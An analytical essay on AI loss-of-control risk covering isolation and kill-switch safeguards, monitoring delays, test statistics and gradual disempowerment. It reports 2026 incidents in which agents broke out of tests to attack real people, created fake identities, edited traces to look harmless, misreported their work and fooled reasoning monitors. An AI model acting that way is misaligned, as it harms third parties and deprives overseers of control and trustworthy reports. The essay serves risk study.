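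The July break-in is good evidence that isolation can be bypassed, since the agents that bypassed it were far from superintelligent. It is much weaker evidence that every system has a fatal flaw. Breaking into research systems and a company's servers is different from gaining control of a power grid or an arsenal, which may also have physical checks. The slow detection is a more direct problem for Luuk's reply, because an attacker has to act before the defenders respond only if the defenders know about the attack.

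### Persuading the people in charge

An AI system that can't break through a chokepoint might persuade somebody to let it through. Luuk answers that in a well-designed organisation, one conversation should never be enough to transfer decisive control. Different people should hold different powers and confirm important requests through a separate channel or with a physical device. He accepts that an AI system that can approach many people at once could make a badly designed organisation fail faster.

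If the system had a 10% chance of persuading each of two engineers, and their decisions were independent, it would have a 1% chance of persuading both. But if both engineers relied on the same report, which the system had written, whatever misled one would probably mislead the other. The second signature would then add much less protection than it would if the engineers decided independently.

Approval can also become a formality. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. An engineer who had to review 300 requests in an eight-hour day would have about a minute and a half for each. The company could have software block or approve routine requests, so that the engineer has time for the few with serious consequences.

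An AI system might also persuade people to change the rules. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems could manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more affordances and permissions. The checks would still work as designed but would enforce weaker rules.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) identified a gap that could make such changes hard to notice. It applied methods from other safety-critical industries to a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. The documents described in some detail how access rules are enforced, but not who writes them. Reviewers examined changes to the company's code one at a time, and nobody was clearly responsible for the combined effect of many small changes. The documents also identified someone who could expand the use of a model, but no counterpart who could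 restrict it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have people in these roles without disclosing it.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to doubt that a very capable AI system would gain power quickly. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and argue that people and institutions decide how much power to give it. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because they have to change how they work and satisfy regulators. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid systems they can't control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the effects of AI to spread over decades, and they propose controlling it with established methods such as audits, monitoring and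 limiting each system to the access it needs.

On this view, T4a fails for much the same reason that an able new employee doesn't run the company within two weeks. The argument is strongest for hospitals, power stations and other places where an AI system needs somebody's permission to begin work. It is weaker for software already connected to the internet, because an AI system that breaks into it doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt it.

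AI companies are also an exception to slow adoption. They use their newest models in their own research before customers or most regulators have seen them. Carlucci and colleagues focus on this use because the models may be able to change the company's code and infrastructure. The July attack came from inside a developer's own research systems.

Like Carlsmith, Stix and colleagues expect people to hand over more control as AI systems become more useful, which would erode the limits elsewhere too. Eventually, they argue, society would reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could get, enough access to cause a disaster, and a malfunction or a conflict between its goals and people's would be enough to cause one. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate probabilities. The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about whether institutions will keep their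 restrictions when these become expensive.

Institutions reacted to the events of 2026, but mostly after the harm. One reaction was the lawsuit. Another, ITPro reports, was OpenAI's agreement to give four outside organisations deep access to its models and internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, where Stix and colleagues work, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

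### OpenAI's layered safeguards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out protections for three stages of a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains the model in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. When employees begin to use the model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After public release, OpenAI adds protections against misuse.

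IT之家 reports that OpenAI concluded from the July incident that it could not rely on sandboxes alone. Its training environments now have no live internet connection. They combine sandboxes with limited permissions, virtual machines (software that acts as a separate computer), and barriers at the edges of the network and the cloud service.

Like the two engineers' approvals, OpenAI's layers protect much less if the same weakness affects them all.

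The model is also less isolated once OpenAI's employees start using it internally. They can give it access to more of the internet and to their Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, system-level protections and monitoring.

OpenAI has also built a central system, described in *Control Room*, that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job has an identification number, which the software checks whenever the job requests output from a model. Once a person or a monitoring program orders a stop, the software refuses further requests. It also refuses all requests if the central system breaks down. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI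 is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research job can keep running after it loses access to the model. A program the model had already started might therefore continue. Control Room also couldn't stop a stolen copy of a model on someone else's computers. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the 35-second figure or said how often it has used the system.

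### When systems act faster than people can respond

The 35 seconds Control Room takes to stop an agent begin only after somebody has noticed a problem and decided to act. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents can act. An agent taking one action per second would complete 1,800 actions in that time. If a person then spent ten minutes deciding what to do, the agent would complete another 600, and 35 more while Control Room stopped it. Eliminating the 35-second delay would prevent only 35 of these 2,435 actions, or 1.4%.

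Automatic stops avoid the delay of waiting for a human decision. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI now stops work automatically if its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. This is a good case for automation because the model should never be online at that stage. In ordinary use, models often need to go online, so it would be harder to program a stop that distinguishes dangerous actions from useful ones.

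Carlucci and colleagues consider human oversight lost when people can no longer limit, check, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. By that standard, a 40-minute delay might be harmless for the electricity company's chatbot but disastrous for its grid operator. The company could also slow the operator down by letting the model work only one switch every five minutes, or eight in 40 minutes. But a grid sometimes needs rapid switching to prevent a blackout, so the company would have to exempt emergencies, and an attacker might then try to fake one.

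Oversight can also fall behind over months. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "control lag", in which significant changes to AI systems come faster than people can assess and respond to them. If a company upgraded a model every two months and each safety review took three, it would make six upgrades in a year but complete only four reviews. The lag would do no harm if the company held back each upgrade until it had finished the review, or if the existing restrictions already covered the new abilities.

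For the same reason, a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what people can oversee does not prove that safeguards have failed, since they may have started with a wide margin. Safeguards can also be inadequate even if the gap narrows. If the company monitored the chatbot better but still left the grid operator free to open every switch, its average level of oversight would rise, but the most dangerous route would remain.

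## Whether the power would be used to do harm

An AI system that could black out a country does no damage unless that ability is used. T6, the last condition in Luuk's chain, is that such power is used to do harm. Luuk equates T6 with the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system's aims match what people intend, and his analysis assumes that the misuse occurs. His other conditions therefore describe how misuse could lead to a catastrophe, but not how likely misuse is. "Alignment" is too narrow a name for T6, because a system that faithfully served a terrorist would also satisfy it.

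### Three sources of harm

Harm can come from a person who wants to cause it, an AI system pursuing aims nobody intended, or an accident involving neither.

A person who wants to use AI to cause harm must get access to a capable system and get it to help. A model's average rate of refusing dangerous requests is a poor guide to whether they will succeed, because an attacker looks for the exceptions. If a filter lets through one wording in 10,000, ordinary users may never find it, but a patient attacker can keep trying until they do, then share it with others.

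When the harm would come from the system's own aims, the risk depends on how the system tends to behave in the situations it meets. A system may pursue the task people gave it by means they would never have approved, which Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls "genie behavior". Or it may have lasting aims of its own, like the power-seeking systems in Carlsmith's argument. Such a system might wait for years before acting, a possibility that Luuk's chain includes as T6b, eventual misuse.

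An accident requires only a mistake, enough access for the mistake to matter, and nothing in place to catch it. An AI grid operator that misreads a faulty sensor could cut power to a city while trying to prevent a blackout. Giving the AI better aims would not prevent this, but more reliable sensors or a second check might.

An incident can have more than one cause. Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each case, the testers had told the models that they had no internet access but had mistakenly left them connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September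 2026 it withdrew that description and blamed the models' behaviour as well. Disconnecting the models from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not have made them less willing to attack.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do in real use. To measure capability, researchers remove obstacles, tell the system to succeed and look for its best result. To measure propensity, they imitate real use, let the system choose its own methods and count how often it does something harmful.

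The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, told AI models to take over part of a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. The result shows that the two Astra models can carry out a difficult attack when told to, but it is not evidence that they would do so unasked.

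A system with a strong propensity to do harm can still cause little of it if the system isn't yet capable enough to succeed often. Suppose a model tries to break into forbidden systems in 20% of its tasks and succeeds in one attempt out of 100. It then breaks into a forbidden system in 0.2% of its tasks. If its successor tries just as often but succeeds half the time, the rate rises to 10%.

### How scale changes a tolerable rate

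Whether a given propensity is tolerable depends on how many opportunities the system has. If the chance of a harmful act is *q* at each of *N* independent opportunities, the chance of at least one harmful act is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of using its power to do harm at each of a million independent opportunities, the chance that it does so at least once is about 63%. Keeping that overall chance below 1% requires a chance of about one in a hundred million at each opportunity.

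| Opportunities | Chance of at least one event if *q* is one in a million | Highest *q* that keeps the chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 1 in 100 billion |

An AI system can quickly have a million opportunities to cause a disaster. If a model ran ten power grid control rooms and made 100 important decisions a day in each, it would make 365,000 in a year. If each decision had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one that year would be about 31%.

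The same arithmetic applies to human users. If one person in a hundred million wanted to commit mass murder, a service with a billion users would have about ten such users.

Safeguards can make a higher rate of attempted harm tolerable. If an independent check stopped 99% of harmful acts, the model running the control rooms could attempt them 100 times as often without increasing the risk. A developer can also reduce the opportunities for harm by keeping the model out of jobs in which one act could be disastrous.

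### What a clean test record can show

A model that completes *n* independent trials without failing may still have a true failure rate above zero, because a model with a low rate will often pass by luck. If the true rate were 3 ÷ *n*, the chance of no failures would be about 5%, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3 ÷ *n*.

For the worst outcomes, testing alone can't establish that a propensity is low enough. A thousand trials without a failure support an upper limit of only 0.3% on the failure rate, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a hundred million would take about 300 million such trials, each closely resembling the real situation. No laboratory could run that many realistic tests of a system in charge of a power grid.

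Deciding what to count as a trial is also hard. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found only the four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. But only 9.2 million records showed signs of possible internet access, and among those the rate was about one in 1.3 million. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of one incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. A model's propensity to do harm therefore depends on the situations in which it is measured, and the rare situations may matter most.

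### Why copies of a model fail together

The formula and the 3 ÷ *n* limit both treat opportunities as independent, like coin tosses. But copies of one AI model are the same program, so whatever makes one copy misbehave will probably affect other copies in the same situation.

Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes an experiment that shows how strong this effect can be. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test in July 2026. Anthropic then restarted the model many times from one point in the record of that test, and it began the attack again in 83% of the reruns. Three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of theirs.

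Shared failures make harm less likely but more severe when it happens. Suppose each of a million copies of an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of misbehaving. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one misbehaves is about 63%. If they are identical and always fail together, the chance is one in a million. The average number of harmful acts is the same in both cases, but identical copies commit them all at once, when people are least able to deal with them.

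Shared failures also make a clean test record less reassuring. Suppose a model misbehaves 83% of the time in a situation that arises in one of every million tasks. A test of 100,000 typical tasks has about a 90% chance of missing that situation. If a news event or a faulty software update later put 10,000 copies of the model in that situation on the same afternoon, about 8,300 would misbehave.

Using one AI to check another gives less protection for the same reason, just as a second engineer's approval adds little when both engineers rely on the same report. Anthropic found that some of its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed another of Mythos 5's attacks. The model had written that the target was simulated, and the monitors accepted the claim.

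### Rates that the AI Security Institute measured

The July attack took place in an exercise that AISI ran 122 times, with seven models, to compare two simulated networks. The models had to find hidden data in a network. AISI gave them internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

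Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of Sol's 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs, but even if those runs were independent, they would only support an upper limit of about 7% on the share of runs with such actions.

The figure for Mythos 5 is also uncertain, because its runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected line of activity, so the nine runs were not nine independent decisions to break the rules.

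In September, AISI published results from a simulation it ran with the filters again switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). These rates count only completed attacks, so they reflect skill as well as propensity. However, AISI also found that Astra engaged in forbidden attack activity more often than the older models.

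Astra often asked for permission before attacking. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes treated as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The older models never asked for permission. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation.

OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results could be accurate, since the tests used different situations, but anyone who had seen only one test would have wrongly predicted the result of the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that an absence of observed failures "does not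 establish reliability across settings".

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them, and that in some tests it failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not quite met the company's standard on either point.

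GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. The two behaviors may be connected, because a model that keeps trying to get around obstacles will finish more tasks, but some of those obstacles are deliberate limits. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits.

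GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, but the reporting does not identify them. Outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short without the rates. Neither failing shows that it aimed to cause harm. Inaccurate reports from a model are still a serious problem, because people who rely on its account of its work may not find out that it has exceeded its authority.

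Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that OpenAI is investigating the causes and hopes to build future models on the same base. New training might remove the causes if they lie in the later stages of training, but if they lie in the base model, they could return in its successors.

### Test-gaming or aims that resist correction

Researchers disagree about what such behaviour shows. The milder interpretation is that the models have learned to beat tests and were given poor instructions. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and in a hacking exercise models get credit for finding the hidden data by any route. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

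The instructions in AISI's exercise were incomplete. OpenAI points out that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task.

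The more worrying reading is that the models are starting to show aims that resist correction. When somebody publicly challenged the code in AISI's July incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI later reran parts of the incident with a summary edited to tell Mythos 5 that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). It sometimes agreed that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead.

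Mythos 5 also erred in only one direction, wrongly concluding that real targets were simulated but never using the opposite error to justify what it was doing. If the model had simply been confused, it should have made some errors of both kinds. AISI calls this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favoured whatever conclusion let it continue.

Better results on particular tests don't show that a model wouldn't use its power to do harm. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is much less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic workplace settings. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, was not reassured when several kinds of misbehaviour fell from high rates to almost zero. Transformer quotes him comparing this to "whack-a-mole", in which developers suppress each symptom but leave the underlying drives in place.

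Several kinds of evidence could separate the two readings:

- **Clearer instructions.** If poor instructions were the whole cause, an explicit limit should end the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation. But GPT-6 Astra still completed some attacks after AISI had spelled out which parts of the simulation were in scope.
- **Changes during training.** If training rewarded the behaviour, it should become more common as training goes on. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records but no increase over time, which counts against the simplest version of the test-gaming explanation. It did not find a definite root cause.
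- **Unfamiliar tests.** A real correction should carry over to situations the developer did not train on. Extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training, which is some evidence against Greenblatt's view.
- **Behaviour after the task.** A model that only wants to pass a test has no reason to continue once it has the answer or the tester calls off the exercise. A model with lasting aims might try to keep its access, pursue the same aim in unrelated tasks or work against being retrained.

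Simulations can't fully show whether a model would use its power to do harm. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The results therefore don't show whether they would have stopped if the target had been real.

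Poor instructions explain some of the incidents, but not Mythos 5's persistence after repeated evidence of harm. There is no good evidence yet that any of these models has a lasting aim of its own. Anthropic's diagnosis of "recklessness" and "biased reasoning" fits the results better than either poor instructions or a lasting aim alone. When Anthropic reran its own incident, Mythos 5 did stop once the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous.

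Recklessness could still satisfy T6 if people gave a reckless system a dangerous task and wide access. But people can limit reckless behaviour by choosing the system's tasks and permissions carefully, and they have a fair chance of seeing it in tests. A system with a lasting aim, however, might behave well in every test and minor job, then act on that aim only when it had enough control to succeed.

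## Gradual change, tipping points and points of no return

Luuk's chain treats each condition as a threshold, so a system either has enough control for a catastrophe or does not. But control could also pass to AI over decades, through many small decisions that each seem sensible. It may then be hard to say where the threshold is, or whether there is one.

A hypothetical tax office has 1,000 trained assessors and gives 50 of their posts to AI each year. Each assessor can train one new colleague a year, so the staff can at most double annually. Reversing the first year's change would take less than a month. After ten years, 500 assessors remain, and returning to full strength would take a year. After 15 years, 250 remain, and it would take two years. After 20 years, no assessors remain to train new ones.

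An auditor might set an alarm for when the office falls to 500 assessors. This is only a threshold in a measurement, because nothing else about the office changes when it passes that number. A tipping point is a level beyond which a system starts to change by itself. The office would have one at 400 assessors if having fewer forced it to close its training school and people then left faster than it could replace them, even if it handed no more posts to AI. A point of no return is the moment after which it is too late to correct the problem. If the AI failed and the office had to be fully staffed again within two years, that moment would come when fewer than 250 assessors remained. If the office had four years to recover, it would come at about 60.

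The office can therefore pass a point of no return without reaching a tipping point. Sienicki and Sienicki add that harm can rise steeply along a smooth curve. They also warn that a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove the loss is permanent. Anyone who claims it is permanent must explain why no realistic way back remains.

### Losing influence by small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over civilisation without any AI system seizing power and without a sudden jump in AI ability. In its account, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of the US economy's output for more than a century, and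 consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology has usually needed living followers, which has limited the damage it could do.

Institutions depend less on people if AI systems can do the same work better or more cheaply. Companies and governments have their own reasons for each replacement. A company that insists on human approval may lose customers to a faster competitor, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. These states need less tax from their citizens, so they have less reason to answer to them.

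Institutions may fail to keep one another in check, because a remedy in one place can create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces the lost wages but leaves people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. The companies, meanwhile, can spend their profits on lobbying and changing public opinion.

People might not notice for a long time that they are losing influence. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while AI systems make a rising share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI-run businesses can outbid them. By then, a strike might cost employers nothing, and an automated police force could break up protests before they grew.

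The point of no return would come somewhere between these two situations, but Kulveit and colleagues do not say where, and they list the search for tipping points among the open research questions. They link plausible mechanisms but do not estimate how likely the whole sequence is. They think people can still intervene, although they know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Whether institutions could take authority back

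Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include feedback that reinforces the loss of influence but not feedback that resists it. People who feel threatened organise, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for limits on the use of AI. The workers whom AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Countries also differ. The European Union's protections for workers might soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party could restrict AI directly. Jedlička therefore expects the path to branch or reverse, and thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives.

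These examples are better evidence that people will resist than that resistance will succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because the studios needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of dependence. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when the harm is still hard to see.

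Jedlička also discusses lock-in, which makes change harder to reverse. After Britain adopted a standard railway gauge in 1846, each new mile of track made switching to a different gauge more expensive. In the same way, authority handed to AI could become harder to take back as companies and public services reorganise around it.

Sienicki and Sienicki focus on whether people can reverse the handover in practice. The tax office may keep the legal right to dismiss its AI system, but that right is of little use once nobody else can assess a tax return. Retaining some experienced staff, an independent fallback system and a rehearsed procedure for changing over would keep the handover reversible.

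Much of the disagreement is about whether resistance grows or weakens as people lose influence. If it weakens, a society could seem stable for years and then suddenly lose its ability to correct itself. A short equation shows how this can happen.

### The simplest tipping equation

The equation is

dx/dt = *a* − *x*²

where *x* is the state of a system, such as the clarity of a lake's water compared with some reference level, and dx/dt is the speed at which *x* changes. The outside conditions are represented by *a*, which changes slowly. The system is at rest when *x*² equals *a*, which happens at √*a* and at −√*a*. If *x* rises slightly above √*a*, *x*² is larger than *a* and *x* falls back. If it drops slightly below, it rises again. So √*a* is a stable state. The other resting point, −√*a*, is the edge of safety, because a system that drops below it keeps falling.

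Suppose a small disturbance moves the system from √*a* to √*a* + *e*. Putting this into the equation gives

de/dt = −2√*a* × *e* − *e*²

When *e* is small, *e*² is negligible, so the disturbance fades at a rate of 2√*a*. As *a* falls, recovery slows, and new random disturbances add to earlier ones that have not yet faded. The variance, a measure of how widely *x* fluctuates, grows in proportion to 1 ÷ √*a*.

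| *a* | Recovery rate | Disturbance left after one unit of time | Variance compared with the start | Push needed to send the system over the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 37% | 2 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 67% | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% | 10 | 0.2 |

When *a* reaches zero, the two resting points meet and the stable state vanishes. When *a* is below zero, *x* falls whatever its value. Most of the warning comes late, because the variance has only doubled by the time *a* is three-quarters of the way to zero.

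The last column shows why the system may collapse before *a* reaches zero. At first the system recovers from a push of 0.5, but by the time *a* is 0.04 it no longer does. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in a similar way, with small disruptions weakening society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

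In the same equation, the tipping point comes before the point of no return. If *a* falls from 0.01 to −0.01, the system has passed its tipping point, but *x* takes about 16 units of time to fall from 0.1 to −0.1. If somebody restores *a* to 0.01 before then, the system recovers. Restoring *a* to 1 would still work after 22 units. The point of no return therefore depends on how strong a correction people can still make.

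Real systems do not fall for ever. They usually settle into another stable state, and it can be hard to bring them back. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, use an equation with two stable states,

dx/dt = *x* − *x*³ + *φ*

where *φ* (phi) represents the outside conditions. A system in the lower state jumps to the upper one when *φ* rises past about 0.385. It does not jump back until *φ* has fallen below −0.385. If *φ* rose in steps of 0.01, reversing the step that caused the jump would achieve nothing, and people would have to reverse more than 70 others as well. Steps that are each reversible alone can add up to a change that is very hard to reverse.

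### Warning signs in lakes and oceans

The equation gives ecologists and climate scientists three signs to look for before a collapse: slower recovery, larger fluctuations and a closer resemblance between each measurement and the next. Successive measurements become more alike because more of each disturbance remains at the next measurement. For example, a clear lake that is close to turning green with algae should take longer to clear after each disturbance.

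Fang and colleagues describe a study of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. The study used sea surface temperatures and salinity from 1900 to 2020. Both the variance of the measurements and the similarity between successive ones increased, as they would if the circulation were losing stability. But these changes can't be used to predict when the circulation would collapse, and nobody knows yet whether it will.

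Simulations allow a stricter test, because the researcher knows where the tipping point is. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) presents a method that raises an alarm when variance grows along the accelerating curve expected near a tipping point rather than along a straight line. The method raised the alarm before the tipping point in all 100 runs of one simulated system. It was worse at locating the tipping point, since estimates made at the earliest alarms placed it far too close and even later estimates varied considerably.

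### Why the signs can mislead

Some harmless changes produce the same signs. For example, a new product might have no users until word of mouth brings in customers faster than they leave. Beyond that point, the number of users grows smoothly from zero. Recovery from disturbances still slows beforehand, as it does before a collapse. In the standard equation for this kind of smooth transition, the variance would grow a hundredfold over the range in which it grows tenfold in the table above, so a stronger warning sign does not imply greater harm.

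Masuda points out that variance also rises if the random disturbances get stronger while the system stays equally stable. If AI trading caused larger shocks in a market, prices would fluctuate more widely even if the market recovered from each shock as quickly as before.

Warning signs look more reliable than they are when researchers study only systems known to have collapsed. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 systems collapse, and that variance rises beforehand in 8 of them but also rises in 200 of the 990 that survive. A researcher who examined only the collapses would find rising variance in 80% of cases, yet only about 4% of all the systems with rising variance (8 of 208) collapse. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to get because they require records of systems that didn't collapse.

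A collapse can also come without the signs. A single large shock can push a stable system over the edge, and so can rapid change. Suppose the safe level that *x* has to follow moves upwards at speed *c*. If *y* is the position of *x* relative to that moving level, the equation becomes

dy/dt = (*a* − *c*) − *y*²

The stable state now vanishes when *c* exceeds *a*, even if *a* never changes. With *a* at 1, the system would recover quickly from disturbances whenever the movement paused, but it couldn't keep up with a speed above 1. If the speed rose suddenly, there would be no long period of growing fluctuations beforehand. Fang and colleagues show the same effect in a simple model of the Earth's temperature. The temperature kept up when conditions changed at a rate of 0.16 but collapsed at 0.18, although the conditions started and ended at the same values.

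This failure matters particularly for AI because institutions that could adjust to a change over 20 years might not be able to adjust to the same change in three. If AI research began to accelerate itself, the pace of change could increase while every institution still appeared to be working well.

In *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026), Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues report that the usual signs also tend to fail when data are limited and successive random disturbances resemble each other. They trained a machine-learning model on about a million simulated examples to estimate how close a system is to tipping. They report that it outperformed the usual signs across 14 systems, including some that tip in ways absent from its training data. Several of the researchers work for the company Kausable, and the result still needs independent testing.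 Their real-world examples include epileptic seizures and power blackouts, which are very different from a government's gradual loss of authority.

### What the equation would need to describe AI

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies this mathematics to AI. In the model, a control parameter, *α* (alpha), varies at random around a critical value. The AI system stays in a safe state with zero loss while *α* is below that value, but jumps to another state when *α* rises above it, with a loss that depends on the size of the jump. Perrier concludes that the chance of an extremely large loss is almost the same as the chance that *α* crosses the critical value. Keeping *α* well below that value would therefore guard against the worst outcomes.

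The proof assumes that the jump grows without limit as *α* approaches the critical value from above. But in Perrier's main example, the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value, so it is tiny just past that point. If the loss is proportional to the jump, a loss ten times as large requires *α* to go a hundred times as far past the critical value. The chance of an extreme loss then depends mainly on how far past it *α* can go, and going only slightly past it may do little harm.

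Perrier also does not settle what *α* represents. It might be computing power, the degree to which a system acts as an agent, or the strength of attacks on its safeguards, and he calls the choice "an open matter of debate". His toy model uses no data. Until somebody finds a real quantity that behaves like *α*, a regulator can't use the mathematics to decide what to limit.

For gradual disempowerment, *x* might be the share of important decisions that people could still overturn, and *a* might be how much institutions depend on people. But the warning signs would appear only if human influence tended to return to a stable level after a disturbance. It might instead decline year after year, like the number of assessors in the tax office. There would then be no tipping point and no reason to expect the signs. There could still be a point of no return, so the absence of warning signs would be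 little evidence of safety.

### The data on AI and institutions

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence. For the economy, they include labour's share of output, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest comparing how much widely read or watched material is made by people with how much is made by AI. The political measures include the complexity of legislation, AI's role in courts and security forces, and whether democratic processes still change outcomes.

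Most of these would show how much authority had passed to AI, but not how easily people could take it back. Drills could measure that directly. A hospital could switch off a non-critical AI system for a day each year and time how long its staff took to reach their normal standard without it. If recovery took two hours one year and 20 hours five years later, it would be getting harder for staff to take over from the AI, whether or not a tipping point existed.

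Statistical warning signs need far more data. Masuda's simulation took 100 measurements at each of up to 50 settings of the outside conditions. A quarterly economic statistic would take 25 years to supply the measurements for one setting, and AI would have changed greatly in that time.

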